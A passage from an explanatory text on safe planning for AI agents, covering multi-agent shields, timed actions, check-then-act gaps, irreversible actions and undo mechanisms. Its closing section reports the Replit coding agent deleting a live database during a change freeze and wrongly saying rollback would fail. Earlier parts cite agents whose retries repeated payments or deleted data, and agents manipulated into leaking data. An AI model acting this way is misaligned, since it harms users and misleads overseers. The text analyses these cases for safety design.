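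### Teams whose members see different things

The partially observable stochastic game extends the POMDP to several agents. It has a set of states S and, for each agent i, a set of actions Aᵢ, a reward function Rᵢ and a set of observations Ωᵢ. The transition function T gives the probability of the next state after a joint action, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations. Each agent's policy can use only that agent's own history of actions and observations. If all agents have the same reward function, the model is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an ordinary POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent.

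Agents that share a goal have no conflict, but they still have difficulty predicting one another. A single agent can choose an action using only its belief about the state, while a team member also has to predict what its teammates will do, which depends on what they have seen.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compares how hard planning is for a team of agents and for a single agent. The problem is to decide whether any joint policy reaches a given expected reward when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. For one agent, this is PSPACE-complete. For two or more, it is NEXP-complete, where NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It is proven that no algorithm can solve every case of the team problem in polynomial time, while for one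 agent this is only expected. The worst cases for a team probably take doubly exponential time. With three or more agents, the problem is just as hard even if their combined observations would reveal the state exactly.

The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a large square grid under rules for which tiles may be neighbours. The environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its position without conferring, and the team loses a point if the two answers break a rule. If both agents see the same position, they must name the same tile. To be sure of never losing a point, the agents have to agree beforehand on a valid tiling of the entire grid. If 40 coin flips pick the two positions, the game lasts only about 40 steps, but the grid has over a million squares. A team that cannot communicate needs a plan in which its members' actions are compatible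 for every combination of things they might see.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

Two vehicles approach a junction, and each can enter or wait.

| | Second vehicle waits | Second vehicle enters |
|---|---|---|
| First vehicle waits | Safe | Safe |
| First vehicle enters | Safe | Collision |

Entering is safe for either vehicle if the other waits. If each vehicle's shield is designed on the assumption that the other will wait, the shields let both enter, and the vehicles collide. If each shield allows only actions that are safe whatever the other vehicle does, both vehicles wait forever. Choosing at random, which protected the defender in the guarding game, is dangerous here. If each vehicle enters with probability 0.1, they collide in 1% of attempts and neither moves in 81%.

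A central shield that controlled both vehicles could allow all three safe combinations. Separate shields cannot, because if each vehicle is free to enter or wait, both might enter, so at least one vehicle has to give up an option. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example with the same structure, in which the first agent's shield can allow the risky action if the second agent promises never to take it. At a junction, this promise would leave the second vehicle waiting forever, but promises can also depend on time. For example, one vehicle could promise to enter only on odd-numbered steps and the other only on even-numbered steps.

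The first agent is safe only if the second keeps its promise, and the second may be relying on the first in the same way. Adalat and colleagues avoid a circular proof by checking all the promises together against a model of the environment. A learning algorithm then chooses from those that pass, picking the set that earns the most reward. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) proves that local shields can be combined into a safe shield for the whole system, but notes that suitable local shields often do not exist.

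When the agents share some equipment, the designer has the easier option of coordinating them through it. A traffic light gives the vehicles a common signal. The storage system could require any program to lock a volume before attaching or deleting it, so that the two actions cannot happen at once.

### Shields for agents that cannot communicate

*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) builds local shields for agents that see different things and have no common signal. The method needs a correct finite model of the environment and a list of unsafe states, and every agent has to follow its shield.

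The program first computes a central shield as if it could see the state. For every state, it then picks a set of allowed actions for each agent so that every combination of those actions is safe. An agent may not be able to tell some states apart, so its local shield allows only actions that are in its set for every state it might be in. If this leaves an agent with no action, the program must divide the permissions differently.

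For example, suppose two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only the first agent can tell which state they are in. If the program fixes the first agent's action, the second has to adapt to a state it cannot see. Fixing the second agent's action works because the first can see the state and adapt. The number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of states, so Melcer and colleagues use a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. No algorithm can find a shield in every case where one exists, and theirs sometimes reports failure when one does.

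The hardest test was a grid on which two agents must move at every step and can see only neighbouring squares. A flashlight shows an agent anything within five squares for one step, then needs time to recharge. The table gives average rewards.

| Grid and recharge time | Local shields, no memory | Local shields, one step of memory | Central shield | No shield | Violations per 100 episodes without a shield |
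|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6, 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 | 7.2 |
| 6 × 6, 4 steps | 53.1 | 68.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 5.1 |
| 6 × 6, 5 steps | −20.6 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 | 5.2 |
| 6 × 6, 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 × 10, 2 steps | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 | 6.9 |
| 10 × 10, 3 steps | −109.6 | 38.1 | 14.5 | 18.3 | 9.3 |

Shielded agents had no violations in any experiment, but local shields considerably reduced reward on the smaller grid, especially when the flashlight took longer to recharge. Remembering one earlier step helped in every case, since an agent that has just seen the other's position can identify safe moves for a short time. On the larger grid, agents with this memory earned more reward than those with a central shield. Melcer and colleagues suggest that a central shield can hinder learning because it allows or blocks an action for reasons the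 agent cannot see.

The rewards are less certain than the absence of violations. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024), a shorter account of the method, gives −0.6 instead of 65.4 for the first entry in the table. Both versions report zero violations for shielded agents.

Some teams need to remember more than one step. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) considers two agents that share a grid but cannot see each other. Their observations never change, so a shield without memory would have to allow the same actions at every step. The designer therefore writes down a sequence of safe states, and a program turns it into a local shield for each agent. The first agent moves down twice and stops. The second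 waits for one step, then moves right twice. Each shield tracks which stages of the plan match what its agent has observed. The shields coordinate the agents by timing, so in this example both must start at the right moment and complete every move on time.

Yang and Yoshida also tested their shields on random 4 × 4 grids with nine obstacles, where the agents chose at random from the allowed actions. Their cautious shield mostly keeps agents in place, while the permissive one allows as many safe moves as the method can find. A shield failure means the shield had no known safe action to allow.

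| Agents | Range of sight | Shield | Collisions | Shield failures | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 squares | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 squares | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1 square | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | None | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | None | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 2 squares | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
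| 3 | 1 square | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

The permissive shield prevented every collision and let far more teams reach their targets. But in 41.4% of runs with three agents that could see one square, a shield failed because it had no safe action to offer. A moving vehicle would still have to do something at that point, so the collision count overstates safety when such failures are common.

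In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis train neural networks to recognise safe actions from experience, which removes the need for a model and a list of unsafe states. These shields greatly reduce violations but do not rule them out, and the method assumes every agent can see the whole state.

All of these shields also depend on every agent using one. If a person drives one of the vehicles at the junction, the other vehicle's shield must treat that driver as part of the environment and allow for anything the driver might do. In the simple version of the junction, the shielded vehicle could then only wait.

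## Actions that take time

In the junction example, entering counted as a single step. A real vehicle takes a few seconds to cross, and another may arrive in the meantime. To plan such actions, an agent needs to model how long each one may last and what has to stay true while it runs.

### Conditions at the start, throughout and at the end

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a standard notation for describing planning problems to software. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) describes the version that added durative actions, which are actions that take time, for the 2002 International Planning Competition. In one example, a crane takes five units of time to load cargo onto a truck.

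| Time | What must be true | What the action changes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Truck and cargo are at the location, crane is empty | Crane holds the cargo, cargo is no longer at the location |
| Throughout | Truck is at the location | – |
| End | Crane holds the cargo | Cargo is in the truck, crane no longer holds it |

Suppose loading runs from time 0 to time 5, and a plan has the truck drive away at time 3. The plan is invalid because driving has the start effect that the truck is no longer at the location, which breaks the "throughout" condition of the loading action. The truck may leave at exactly time 5, because "throughout" excludes the two end points. If the designer also required the truck to be there at the end of loading, the truck would have to leave slightly after time 5, because Fox and Long's "no moving targets" rule forbids two actions from using the same fact at the same instant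 if one of them changes it.

The example also has a gap, because it requires the crane to be empty at the start but includes no effect that makes it stop being empty. As written, the model would let a planner start loading a second item with the same crane at time 1, since a planner, like a shield, can rule out only the conflicts that its model describes.

Suppose deleting a volume is a ten-minute action that requires that no service attach the volume while it runs. A planner in charge of every program would reject a plan in which a deployment attaches the volume in minute four. But the storage agent does not control the deployment program, so stating the condition does not prevent the attachment. The designer can enforce the condition with a start effect that marks the volume as closed to new attachments, provided the storage system blocks attachments to marked volumes.

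Agents also need to be careful about when they count a resource as used or available. In another example from Fox and Long, the model of a rover subtracts all the energy for a drive when the drive starts, and adds the energy from a recharge only when the recharge ends. This prevents parallel activities from using energy that is already committed or not yet available. By the same reasoning, the storage agent should count space as free only when a deletion has finished.

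### When the duration is random

In the loading example, the duration is fixed. In a semi-Markov decision process, the time until the next decision is random. Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan (2001), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Concurrent Temporally Extended Actions*, use this model for "options", which are courses of action such as driving to another room. An option has a policy, a set of states in which it can begin, and a probability of ending in each state it reaches. The best value obtainable from state s is

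V(s) = maxᵤ [ r(s, u) + Σₛ′ Σₖ γᵏ P(s′, k | s, u) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, u) is the expected discounted reward while option u runs, and P(s′, k | s, u) is the probability that u ends in state s′ after k steps. If every option took one step, the equation would be the ordinary one for a Markov decision process.

The equation uses the whole distribution of durations because jobs with the same average duration can have different values. Suppose a job earns 1 on completion and γ is 0.9. If the job always takes 10 steps, it is worth 0.35 at the start. If it takes 1 step or 19 steps with equal probability, the average is still 10, but the job is worth 0.52.

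An agent can save time by running several options at once. Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan prove that the model stays semi-Markov if the options are Markov and control separate parts of the state. An option is Markov if its choices and its chance of ending depend only on the current state. In their factory example, delivering a part and loading a part both change the robot's position, so they cannot run together, but either can run alongside an inventory process that changes only whether a part is ready. In a simulated building with locked doors, an agent that could run options at once found better plans than one that ran them one at a time.

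The storage agent can delete one volume while it checks another, but deleting and attaching the same volume at the same time violates the second condition. A job that times out after ten minutes violates the first condition unless the designer adds the elapsed time to the state.

The designer also has to decide when a group of options counts as finished. The agent can interrupt the rest as soon as one ends, or wait for all of them. If each of two independent options has a 10% chance of ending at every step, the first ends after 5.3 steps on average and the last after 14.7. Interrupting therefore lets the agent make a new decision much sooner, but it leaves some work half done.

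### Observations that go out of date

Sensing takes time too. In *Temporal Planning with Incomplete Knowledge and Perceptual Information*, Carreno, Petillot and Petrick (2022) give each sensing action a duration and produce a tree of timed schedules, with a branch for each possible finding. In their example, an underwater robot has to make sure two valves are closed. Sensing a valve takes five units of time. If the valve is open, the robot has to close it and report to the surface, and it may need to recharge from a vessel that is available only at certain times. The planner has to make every branch fit these limits before the robot sets out.

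Their method assumes that a fact, once known, never becomes unknown again. The storage agent cannot assume this. Suppose an idle volume becomes live with probability 1% a minute and then stays live. After two quiet readings, the probability of "live" is 1/325. If t minutes then pass without a new observation, it becomes

Pr(live) = 1 − (324/325) × 0.99ᵗ

| Minutes since the readings | Probability of live | Expected reward for deleting |
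|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.3% | −0.17 |
| 30 | 26% | −12.4 |

The readings justify a deletion for only about 100 seconds. After that, the probability is above 1/51, the point at which deletion stops paying.

The order of work can therefore matter as much as the number of checks. If the agent gets two quiet readings for each of 30 volumes and then deletes one volume a minute, it will delete 4.3 live volumes on average. If it instead checks each volume immediately before deleting it, the average is 0.09. A rule that requires two quiet readings in the log would allow both procedures unless it also limited the age of the readings.

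### Changes between an agent's check and its action

Security researchers call this problem "time of check to time of use". In the classic case, a program checks that a user may open a file, and an attacker makes the file name point to a different file before the program opens it. A language-model agent leaves a longer gap between the check and the action, because the model usually has to read the result and decide what to do next.

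Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 simulated tasks involving banking, travel, office software and the messaging service Slack. In 56 of the reference solutions, the agent reads something, such as a calendar, and later acts as if it had not changed. Nobody changed the data during the tasks, so the figure counts opportunities for error rather than actual errors.

They then tried three remedies on an agent based on GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of exposed plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught only 14% of the exposed sequences in the agent's own plans. Combining two tools into one worked much better, cutting the average gap between calls in the Slack tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three remedies, the share of executed runs containing a gap fell from 12% to 8%, or from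 about eight tasks to five if each task ran once. The main text does not explain why the share was so much lower than one would expect from 55 exposed plans.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the data while agents were working. It tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. On one page, the agent was to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, but the price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was planning. On others, an advertisement moved under the spot the agent was about to click, or a one-time password expired.

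The agents failed in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case. All 15 successes involved layout changes and came from three agents, which handled them because they select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. Every agent failed every case involving changed data or an expired step, since identifying the right button does not help when, for example, the price beside it has changed. The researchers timed the changes on their own pages to fall during planning, so the failure rate measures how often these agents miss a change, not how often changes happen in ordinary browsing.

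Jiang and colleagues next gave one of the agents a program that records changes to the page while the model plans. Just before the agent acts, the program checks the record and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. Over ten runs of each case, the share of cases with at least one failure fell from 100% to zero. Warning the agent in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The program added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

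However, cancelling an action can leave a task unfinished, and the experiment did not measure how many tasks the protected agent completed. Many websites also change for harmless reasons, which can trigger needless cancellations. The evidence on this subject is limited. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a 2026 survey, includes only these two papers in its category for the problem.

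### Rechecking, locks and conditional writes

Rechecking shortens the gap between the final check and the action but does not eliminate it. In the browser experiment, this gap was about 0.13 seconds, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning. For the storage agent, a gap of 0.13 seconds would add only 0.002 percentage points to the probability that the volume is live. The gap matters more if an attacker can choose when the change happens, though Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker could hardly predict when the gap would occur.

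A lock can prevent other programs from changing something between the agent's check and its action. The agent has to take the lock before the check and keep it until the action is complete. If the model thinks for ten minutes in between, other programs that need to change the same thing may have to wait that long. A time limit on the lock limits the wait, but then the agent may act after the lock has expired.

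A conditional write leaves other programs free to make changes. The agent sends its action with a condition, such as "delete this volume if nobody has attached it since 10:05", and the storage system checks the condition and acts in one indivisible step. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers offer something similar, or let an agent briefly freeze part of a page, but neither is a standard browser feature.

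The table shows these remedies applied to the storage agent 30 minutes after its two quiet readings, assuming that new readings are instantaneous and independent and that the storage system records every attachment.

| How the agent proceeds | Probability that a deleted volume is live |
|---|---|
| Deletes on the old readings | 26% |
| Deletes after one new quiet reading | 3.8% |
| Deletes after two new quiet readings | 0.44% |
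| Uses a conditional write on the old readings | 0.42% |
| Has held a lock since before the old readings | 0.31% |

One new reading is not enough, even though it gives the agent three quiet readings in total. The conditional write blocks the deletion of about a quarter of the volumes. Neither it nor the lock can correct a reading that was wrong from the start, so some risk remains.

When a single tool call combines a check with an action, such as checking a volume and then deleting it, the model also cannot consider the result of the check before the action happens. The designer has to write the decision rule into the tool's code, which is easy for a fixed threshold but much harder for a judgement about what a user would want.

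### Thinking while the world moves

If the storage agent thinks for a minute after the second reading, the expected reward for deletion falls by about 0.5, which is more than the agent would lose by making two further checks. Thinking is worthwhile only if it improves the decision by more than that. Most tests of language models leave out this loss because nothing in the test changes until the model acts.

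*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone whose clock keeps running while the model generates text. One task is to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. The table shows how GPT-5 performed with three amounts of reasoning.

| GPT-5's reasoning setting | Tasks requiring a series of changes, solved | Timed tasks, solved |
|---|---|---|
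| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

When the researchers stopped the clock during generation, the high setting solved 34.4% of the timed tasks. Slowness therefore explains many of the failures, but about two thirds of the tasks still went unsolved. Slow or unreliable servers can also make an agent miss a deadline, and some tasks required several actions in quick succession, which the test software could not fully support. Newer models have replaced all those tested, so the pattern is better evidence about current agents than the scores are.

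When a situation changes while an agent is thinking, the agent can fail by reasoning for too long or too little. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in three games that move on after the model has produced a set number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models generate. If the agent has not chosen an action by then, the game uses a default. An agent that reasoned at length scored an average of 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step, but only 0.05 with 4,000. In one game of Snake, it planned from an old position and steered into a wall. Another agent always answered within the allowance, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

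The proposed remedy runs two models in parallel. A slow model plans continuously, while the other reads the latest state and the unfinished plan, then chooses an action before each deadline. This combination scored 0.58 under the greatest time pressure and 0.50 on the hardest games. Cutting the slow model off at the deadline worked badly because its unfinished reasoning rarely contained a usable action.

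In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide when to stop thinking. During training, the game continued and new observations arrived while the model reasoned, and the time pressure gradually increased. The table gives results for a version of Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road, that the model had not trained on.

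| Training | Tokens per game step | Won | Lost through a wrong move | Lost by acting too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 400 | 49.2% | 0.0% | 50.8% |
| Game waits for the model | 200 | 8.0% | 0.0% | 92.0% |
| Game waits for the model | 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Fixed limit on thinking | 400 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed limit on thinking | 200 | 27.8% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
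| Fixed limit on thinking | 50 | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| New method | 400 | 94.6% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| New method | 200 | 91.8% | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| New method | 50 | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

A fixed limit prevented late actions, but when time was short it replaced most of them with wrong ones. The new method allowed some late actions and some wrong ones, but won far more often. With plenty of time, the fixed limit did slightly better.

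A separate experiment with Snake measured how much each part of the training contributed. With 200 tokens per step, letting new observations into the model's reasoning raised the average reward on familiar tasks from 0.56 to 0.94. With 50 tokens, it raised the reward only from 0.55 to 0.60, and gradually increasing the pressure then raised it to 0.85. Increasing the pressure this way requires control over how fast the world changes, which a designer has in a game but not in a warehouse. Schneider and colleagues also tested only one small model in two simple games, so it is unclear how well the method would transfer to an agent managing storage.

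### Stopping halfway

Interrupting an action that has effects at both its start and its end can leave a state that nobody planned for. If the loading action stops at time 3, the cargo is hanging from the crane, neither at the location nor in the truck. Fox and Long's notation represents this state through the start effects, but it has no rule for what happens after an interruption. A designer has to add another action that finishes the loading or sets the cargo down.

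*Probabilistic Hybrid Action Models for Predicting Concurrent Percept-driven Robot Behavior* (Beetz and Grosskreutz, 2005) describes plans for an office delivery robot that allow for the frequent interruptions robots face. A routine needs exclusive control of the wheels to move the robot, so two routines cannot steer at once. A more urgent routine can take that control away. The original routine detects this, abandons its route, and later computes a new one from wherever the robot has ended up. It also has a clean-up procedure that shuts down the navigation process. Robots using such plans ran for more than 93 hours in a crowded museum, and a planning program revised their routes about 3,200 times without the control processes blocking one another.

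Restarting works for navigation because the robot can plan a route from almost any position. Deletion is different because a half-deleted volume is neither "live" nor "idle". Some of its data is gone, but its space may not yet be available. If a service attaches the volume in minute four of a ten-minute deletion, stopping leaves the service with damaged data, and continuing destroys the rest. With a 1% chance of attachment each minute, the chance of this conflict during the job is 9.6%. Blocking attachments when the deletion begins prevents the conflict, but a service that needs the volume may then fail to start.

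Stopping the agent may not stop its action. Once the agent has sent a deletion command, the storage system may continue deleting even if an operator shuts the model down. The shutdown then removes the only program monitoring the job and may leave a lock that nobody will release. To make a stop command safe, the designer has to specify whether each long action should halt at once, finish, or continue to a point where it can pause. The designer also has to test the command partway through an action as well as between actions.

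## Outcomes that vary and cannot be undone

To represent a deletion that may finish, fail or stop halfway with the transition function T, a designer must know how often each result occurs. For a new tool or a rare fault, these frequencies may be unknown, and the designer can only list the possible results. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, describe non-deterministic planning as a variant of probabilistic planning in which the transition probabilities are missing or unknown. The model gives a set of possible next states for each state and action, as a shield's partial model does. In the basic version, the agent can see which state it has reached.

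### Three kinds of plan

*Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) classifies plans by what they guarantee. A weak plan has some chance of reaching the goal. A strong plan reaches the goal whatever outcomes its actions have. A strong cyclic plan may repeat steps, but it can still reach the goal from every state it might lead to, and it ends only at the goal.

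Suppose a robot has to enter a room. Pushing the door may open it or leave it shut. The room also has a back entrance that is always open, at the end of a long corridor.

| Plan | Kind | If the door would open on the third push | If the door never opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push once, then walk through | Weak | Fails after one push | Fails after one push |
| Push until the door opens, then walk through | Strong cyclic | Enters after three pushes | Pushes forever |
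| Push once and, if the door stays shut, take the corridor | Strong | Enters by the corridor | Enters by the corridor |

Without the corridor, no strong plan exists. If a push could also break the handle and leave the door shut for good, no strong cyclic plan would exist either, because the robot could then not reach the room.

### When retrying works

A strong cyclic plan relies on a fairness assumption. If the agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, every possible outcome must occur infinitely often. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) notes that this guarantees that retrying eventually succeeds. The door satisfies the assumption with probability 1 if each push independently has the same nonzero chance of opening it. However, the assumption doesn't limit the number of attempts. With a 10% chance per push,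 the door is still shut after 20 pushes 12% of the time, and after 100 pushes about 0.003% of the time.

A designer can also treat some actions as fair and others as unfair, as *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (2018) proposes. The planner looks for a strong cyclic plan if every action is fair, and for a strong plan if none is.

Whether a plan works can depend on how its actions are labeled. In an example from *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021), action a leads from the start to one of two middle states, and action b leads from either of them to the goal or back to the start. The only possible policy succeeds if both actions are fair and fails if an adversary picks the outcomes. It also fails if b is fair only when a eventually stops recurring, because the agent must repeat a every time b fails. An agent that restarts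 a service after each failed attempt has the same problem if the restart erases progress that the next attempt needs.

The assumption fails when a fault is permanent. Suppose the door is locked with probability 10% and otherwise stiff, and a stiff door opens on half of all pushes. Each failed push doubles the odds that the door is locked, so after five failures the probability is 78%. A loop that only repeats the push makes no use of this evidence. Because the robot cannot see whether the door is locked, it needs a plan that works in both cases, such as pushing once and then taking the corridor if the door stays shut. *Strong Planning under Partial Observability* (Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, 2006) gives an algorithm that finds a strong plan for an agent with incomplete information whenever one exists.

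Retrying can also do harm when each attempt has side effects. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and repeats the payment until it receives a confirmation. Every payment goes through, but one confirmation in five gets lost. The loop is a strong cyclic plan for receiving a confirmation, and it ends with probability 1, but the agent pays 1.25 times on average and pays more than once 20% of the time.

Language-model agents make this mistake often. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that write code to operate simulated everyday apps. When a block of code failed after some of its changes had taken effect, the agent rewrote the block and continued. In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, this recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. The estimated rate was 24.6% after weighting for how the sample was drawn. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated something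 the agent had already done. The others deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A rule that flagged repeated calls caught 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all the harm.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

In classical planning, an action is reversible if later actions can restore the state that existed before it (*POLAR*, 2026). *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) adds practical conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state must be fully recorded, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The paper also sorts tool calls into five classes.

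| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state, with no outsider involved | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
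| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without authorisation |

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that language-model agents can call. Under their provisional labels, 115 of the 203 tools that change something are in R4. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the provisional labels and 67 were stricter.

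### What a snapshot is worth

A storage agent that leaves a volume alone can still choose tomorrow whether to keep or delete it. Deleting the volume removes that choice, so irreversibility raises the value of waiting for information. A snapshot, which is a saved copy of the volume, lets somebody restore the data after a mistaken deletion. Suppose taking a snapshot adds a loss of 0.3 but reduces the loss from deleting a live volume from 50 to 2. The remaining 2 is the harm done before the data is back.

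The agent now needs only one check. If the reading is quiet, it takes a snapshot and deletes the volume. The expected value is

0.72 × 1 − 0.02 × 2 − 0.2 − 0.74 × 0.3 = 0.258

The first two terms cover idle and live volumes that give a quiet reading. The check always subtracts 0.2, and the snapshot subtracts 0.3 in the 74% of cases where the reading is quiet.

| Plan | Probability of deleting a live volume | Value if the check misses 10% of live volumes | Value if it misses 40% |
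|---|---|---|---|
| Two checks, delete | 0.002 | 0.20 | −1.31 |
| No check, snapshot, delete | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One check, snapshot, delete | 0.02 | 0.258 | 0.12 |
| Two checks, snapshot, delete | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The snapshot's greater advantage, shown in the last column, is that the snapshot plan still comes out ahead if the checks are worse than the agent assumes. An agent that relies on checks alone loses heavily in that case. The snapshot also saves data whose importance the agent cannot see, such as records that the owner must keep by law but has stored on an idle volume.

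Suppose the agent has one quiet reading, and an owner who never errs will be back tomorrow. Waiting for the owner has an expected reward of 36/37, or about 0.97. Without a snapshot, the agent's best choice today is to leave the volume alone, for a reward of 0, so waiting gains 0.97. With a snapshot, the agent can delete today for an expected reward of 0.62, so waiting gains 0.35. If a day's delay does 0.5 units of harm, the agent should wait if there is no snapshot and delete today if there is one.

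However, the snapshot plan deletes ten times as many live volumes as the two-check plan without a snapshot, and if the snapshot fails, the loss is 50 again. The snapshot plan is therefore better only if restoration succeeds at least 94% of the time. If the designer limits the probability of permanent loss to 0.001, restoration has to succeed at least 95% of the time.

### Building in a way back

A dry run reports what a command would change without changing anything. It can show that a command would delete the wrong volumes, but not whether the volume it is meant to delete is live. Staging holds changes until somebody approves them. For example, when users of the coding platform Replit publish a database change, Replit flags anything that could remove data and lets them test the app on a migrated copy of the live database.

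Repeatable operations, which programmers call idempotent, have the same effect whether the agent runs them once or several times. "Set the balance to 100" is repeatable, but "add 100 to the balance" is not. Payments can be made repeatable if each one carries a reference number and the bank ignores any second request with the same number. This works only if the agent reuses the number when it retries a payment. *ACRFence* (2026) describes a failure in which software restores an agent to a point before a transfer, the model generates a new reference number, and the bank accepts the retried call as a new transaction.

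A compensating action makes up for an earlier one without erasing it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a visa, it can cancel both bookings, though it may still owe a fee. *POLAR* traces the method to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem on the "saga" pattern and describes two systems that adapt it to language models. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions for each step in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions for a separate undo agent and uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or reverse a group of actions.

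Rollback restores a saved state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always roll back an agent's context (the text the model works from) by cutting it short, but can roll back the world only partly. Restoring the context alone is risky because it removes the agent's evidence of what it has already done. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the context and the environment together, and keeps information from the abandoned attempt. *DART* (2026) refuses a rollback that would cross an irreversible effect or invalidate later work that depends on the failed step.

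### How well undo works in practice

In public reports, these mechanisms rarely achieve a full recovery. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined 50 programs for running AI agents and found 128 reports of people using a recovery mechanism in real work. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure. Rollback fully recovered the run in one of 15 reports, and resuming from a checkpoint did so in one of 27. People whose undo worked have little reason to write about it, so the true success rates are probably higher. But the reports don't support assuming the 94% that the storage agent needs.

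Undoing an edit can erase work that someone else has done since. In controlled tests, Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, simulated a colleague editing a different paragraph, and then undid the program's edit. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A merge that compared the versions removed only the program's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged so a person could resolve the conflict.

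The same problem occurred in a database. The program created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Undoing the program's action deleted the table, which returned the database to its earlier state but also deleted the new row. A test that only compares the state before the action with the state after the undo would count this as a success. In Git, a program that stores successive versions of code, the standard undo command removed a colleague's later change and left the agent's own change in place. These small constructed examples show possible failures but don't measure how often they happen.

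Some effects cannot be rolled back. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. It distinguishes between correcting an agent's stored facts, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment, which is the rarest of the three. Hapuarachchi found no coding-agent program that offered compensation for outside effects. Deleting a sent message does not make its readers forget it. A refund returns the money only if the recipient cooperates, and it doesn't undo anything the recipient did in the meantime.

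Disclosed data is the hardest case because an action that looks like reading can also disclose data. For example, an agent can leak private text by including it in the address of a web page it opens. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs in which attackers had manipulated an agent, and could link 29 successful attacks to particular actions. A rule requiring approval for every action that writes something would have stopped the agent in 18 of these attacks. A rule that also treated web visits as possible leaks once the agent had read data would have stopped it in all 29.

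### Three destructive actions

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent later attributed its commands to panic over queries that had returned nothing. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but an empty result is ambiguous, since it may mean missing data, a failed connection or a query to the wrong place. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

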